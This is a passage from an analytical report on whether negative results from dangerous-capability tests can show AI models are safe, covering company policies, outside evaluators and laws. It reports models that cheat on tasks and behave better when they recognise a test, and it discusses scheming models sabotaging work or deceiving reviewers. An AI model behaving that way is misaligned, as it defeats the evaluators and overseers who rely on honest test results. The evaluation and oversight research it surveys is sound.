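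The reviewers also disputed the premise about stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. In response, the reviewers cited two accidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents happened without stealth, because someone had access to an important system and the usual checks failed.

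Knight Capital is a poor example by the reviewers' own standard, because its loss fell below their $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike outage is a good example because it shows that ordinary oversight can let through a single change that causes severe harm. It was an accident, so it does not show that a scheming model would succeed, but a model with that kind of access might need to deceive its reviewers only once.

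The reviewers' broadest objection would apply to any safety case that consists only of test results. Aviation, car making, nuclear power and medical devices all require evidence about how a company builds and controls its product, as well as product tests. An AI company changes its models between major releases, so it needs a way to ensure that results for one version still apply to the next. It also needs people with the authority to stop a release. For systems that could cause severe harm, the reviewers cite a typical requirement of about one failure in a billion. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 attempts without a failure, so the same calculation for one in a billion gives about three billion attempts. Other industries are therefore an awkward precedent for anyone who defends capability tests on the grounds that no field demands proof, because those industries still require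 more than product tests.

### When the model is capable

Once a model has a dangerous capability, the safety case has to rest on safeguards and on evidence about how the model behaves. Some companies already have to make this kind of case for biology. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 (a system card is a developer's published account of its tests), Anthropic treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and the company released it with additional biological safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a stronger model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and Fable's safeguards allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone.

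Anthropic still uses negative results for a higher threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams with biological expertise used Mythos 5.2. No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put it above. Without knowing that, nobody outside the company can tell how close the model is to the threshold.

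The case for safeguards also depends partly on negative results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the testers tried compared with the people who will attack the model after release. The company can watch for successful attacks and repair the safeguards as long as it hasn't published the model's weights.

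Evidence about behaviour has to support a different claim, that the model would not cause serious harm even if it could. Ordinary use may differ from the tests, and a rare input may produce behaviour that no evaluator has seen. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

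Behavioural tests are also vulnerable to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. If a model behaves better when it does so, the results will be too favourable. Anthropic checks for evaluation awareness by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this appeared to influence a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

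These percentages do not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either. A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. An evaluator who had run only the version with the line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating without it by a factor of about five. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

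## Have AI companies and governments acted on the warning?

Some leading companies have acted on the warning since 2025, mostly for biological weapons. They considered how likely their tests were to miss a dangerous capability, and when they could not tell, they strengthened the model's safeguards instead of treating a negative result as proof that the ordinary ones were enough. Their written policies require less than this, and Anthropic has dropped its most specific rules on elicitation and safety margins. Governments accept the warning in their reports, but their laws still leave companies much freedom to decide how much testing is enough.

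### Stronger safeguards without a positive result

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, although its tests had not shown that the model needed them. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and that some outside testers found it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

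The company's policy at the time required Anthropic to apply the higher safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The new filters used for these safeguards needed extra computing power and blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic still relied on negative results elsewhere in the same decision, when it concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next, stricter set of safeguards and that the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold.

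OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability and turned on the matching safeguards, although it wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic had been preparing its safeguards since the release of the previous model, which made caution easier. A company faces a harder choice when its safeguards are not good enough, because it then has to hold the model back, as Anthropic did in November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development.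 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model and said that no incident had prompted it.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic has also become less willing to rely on negative results when evaluating whether its models can automate AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for this capability, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The judgement had become more subjective than the company liked, so Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. Its policy would have required the report only if the model had crossed the threshold.

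Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The company would meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research.

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

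This is nearly the opposite of treating a negative result as proof. But the declaration commits Anthropic to less than it would have a year earlier. Under its older policies, the company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its current policy separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but the weaker commitment also makes it easier for the company to admit that a model has crossed a threshold.

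### What the policies require of the tests

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, required the company to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold safety margin, measured in the scale of training, between a tested model and the threshold. The October 2024 version replaced these numbers with more general requirements that evaluators match the effort expected of potential attackers and informally estimate how further progress would affect the results. Under the May 2025 version, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The July 2026 version has no specific rule on either elicitation or safety margins.

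Anthropic explained that fixed methods go out of date, and that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It had learned this partly by missing its own targets. In a review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not predict the buffer confidently with the available techniques. The company considered the risk from both lapses small.

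Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but its reasoning is only partly convincing. Uncertainty about how much a test might have missed is a good reason to distrust a factor of six, but it is just as good a reason to want a larger one. Now that the company has dropped the number, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept any margin.

Anthropic now expects developers to make a "strong argument" that their systems will not cause catastrophic harm, and it publishes its own in regular risk reports. Under its policy, an argument about sabotage by a misaligned model can rely heavily on the model's limitations while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument should also draw on monitoring, restrictions on the model's access, and evidence about its behaviour.

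Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, follows this plan. The first of its eight claims about misalignment is the inability argument, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and how well the company's safeguards would contain the harm. Anthropic treats negative results here as conditional evidence, since the limitations it lists include the possibilities that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness is more common than it thinks.

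OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written more directly about how hard testers should push a model. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said that its evaluations should approximate what the attackers in its threat model could get out of a system. That means testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best scaffolding available, and fine-tuning the model if the company plans to release its weights. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, meant to flag a model before it gets there, and may adjust them if progress becomes too fast for that margin to give enough warning. Neither company committed to a margin of a particular size.

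### How well the companies support their claims

Reviewers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers capability testing, was 17%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have reached only 39% on this part, compared with 75% on governance.

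Google DeepMind's 50% for its elicitation effort was therefore a relatively good score. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and without that definition it is hard to say how large a safety margin should be. Most scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, so their policies do little to address dangers that nobody has written a test for.

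These scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than it promises. The reviewers also compared a young field with industries that have had decades to develop their practices, and their scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Still, a company that adopted every leading practice its peers already used would have scored 54% overall, three times the median, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

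Stein-Perlman (2025), who tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticised the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. His main complaint was that the companies reported results, often showing strong performance by the model, then concluded that the model was not too dangerous, usually without explaining how the conclusion followed. For biology and hacking, readers often could not tell what score would have changed the company's conclusion. He also argued that the companies' tests drew out too little of what the models could do, and that the companies disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how much the tests had missed.

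Anthropic had already conceded part of the point about elicitation in its 2024 review, saying it was now tracking the gaps systematically. The complaint about explanations has lasted longer, and Mowshowitz made much the same criticism of Anthropic over Mythos 5.2 in 2026.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot examine by testing the model alone. Apollo's example is the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose during development, long before any test of the final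 model could have caught it.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of employees. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined piece of work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

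Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states its objection in its title. An evaluator with staff-level access can still run a weak test, and the company can advertise that access. Access can strengthen a negative result, but only if it makes the evaluator less likely to miss the capability. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recommends giving evaluators somewhat deeper access than users will have, such as a model without safety filters or harmlessness training, and ideally permission to fine-tune it. This gives evaluators an advantage over users, like the advantage a strong red team has over likely attackers. They need even deeper access to test what people could do with the model if its weights were stolen or published.

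METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far that access to internal data can change a reviewer's conclusion. In a review of the August risk report, METR said that Anthropic had understated how much its progress was accelerating. An outsider without internal data would have had little basis for saying so. But in METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. The public can therefore read METR's conclusion but cannot check much of the evidence for it.

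That trust depends on the independence of METR and of evaluators generally. More than 100 researchers and others signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, to have no AI companies as owners, to do no other significant business with them, and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They also want each company to admit several evaluator organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

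Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's separate, more detailed standard is too weak. The standard's check on employment ties does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Rules about payment also cannot remove an evaluator's incentive to be gentle with a company whose permission they expect to need again next year. METR's criticism of the August report suggests that evaluators do not always give in to this pressure, though one critical review is little evidence of how the next evaluator will behave.

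Anthropic recognises the same problem in its policy. Its external reviewers should understand how dangerous-capability evaluations can mislead, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. But a full external review is mandatory only when a risk report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. Anthropic's trustees can also request one.

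### What governments ask for

Official reports, including the *Singapore Consensus*, do not treat a negative result as proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release. When Britain's AI Security Institute set out its approach to evaluations in 2024, it wrote that its tests were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety, and that it did not aim to designate any system as safe.

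The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concluded that evaluations alone could not determine whether an AI model was safe, and recommended combining them with incident reports and monitoring after release. It also criticized the policy proposals of the time for letting companies choose which evaluations to run and for not ensuring that bad results led to action.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, only partly addresses that complaint. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. The law makes a company's promises enforceable, but it does not specify how hard evaluators must try or how large a margin they must leave. SaferAI's reviewers note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is harder to prove that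 a company broke a promise to test "as appropriate" than that it missed a specific target, such as the sixfold buffer that Anthropic promised and missed. The law may therefore discourage specific commitments, which would be the most useful to outsiders.

Companies have also influenced legislators. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If companies weaken their frameworks, later laws may build on weaker standards.

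The European Union asks for more. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. Under the code, evaluators should match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage and reduce the risk that a model deceives them during a test. Companies must also include a safety margin for possible under-elicitation. The code doesn't fix the size of that margin, so companies must justify it case by case.

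### Declaring and justifying assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a stricter rule. A developer that uses evaluations to argue for safety would have to publish and justify every assumption behind the argument, and outside experts would review the justifications. For an existing model, the developer would have to show that it had considered all the relevant threats, that a model which fails the proxy task must also fail the dangerous one, and that its evaluators had drawn out the model's full ability. If the experts found the justification inadequate, development of a high-risk system would stop, just as it would if a test had revealed a danger.

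Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger comes from human attackers, but they see no current way to justify them for a model acting on its own. Applied strictly, their rule would stop work on any system thought capable of causing a catastrophe by itself. This is the main obstacle to adopting the rule, except for people who already favour a halt, who will consider it a merit.

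Governments could adopt the disclosure requirement without the automatic halt. Assumptions are much easier to challenge when a company discloses them. Disclosure helped the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, for example, because they could press the company on weaknesses it had declared itself.

Barnett and Thiergart also think evaluations can be useful when nobody can justify their assumptions. A company or regulator can decide in advance that a positive result will trigger an action, such as stronger security or a halt to training. The trigger may come too late if a model moves from a harmless precursor skill to the dangerous capability between two tests. Testing more often reduces that risk but leaves less time for elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic found that testing every three months prioritised frequency over thoroughness, and it extended the interval to six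 months of improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute.
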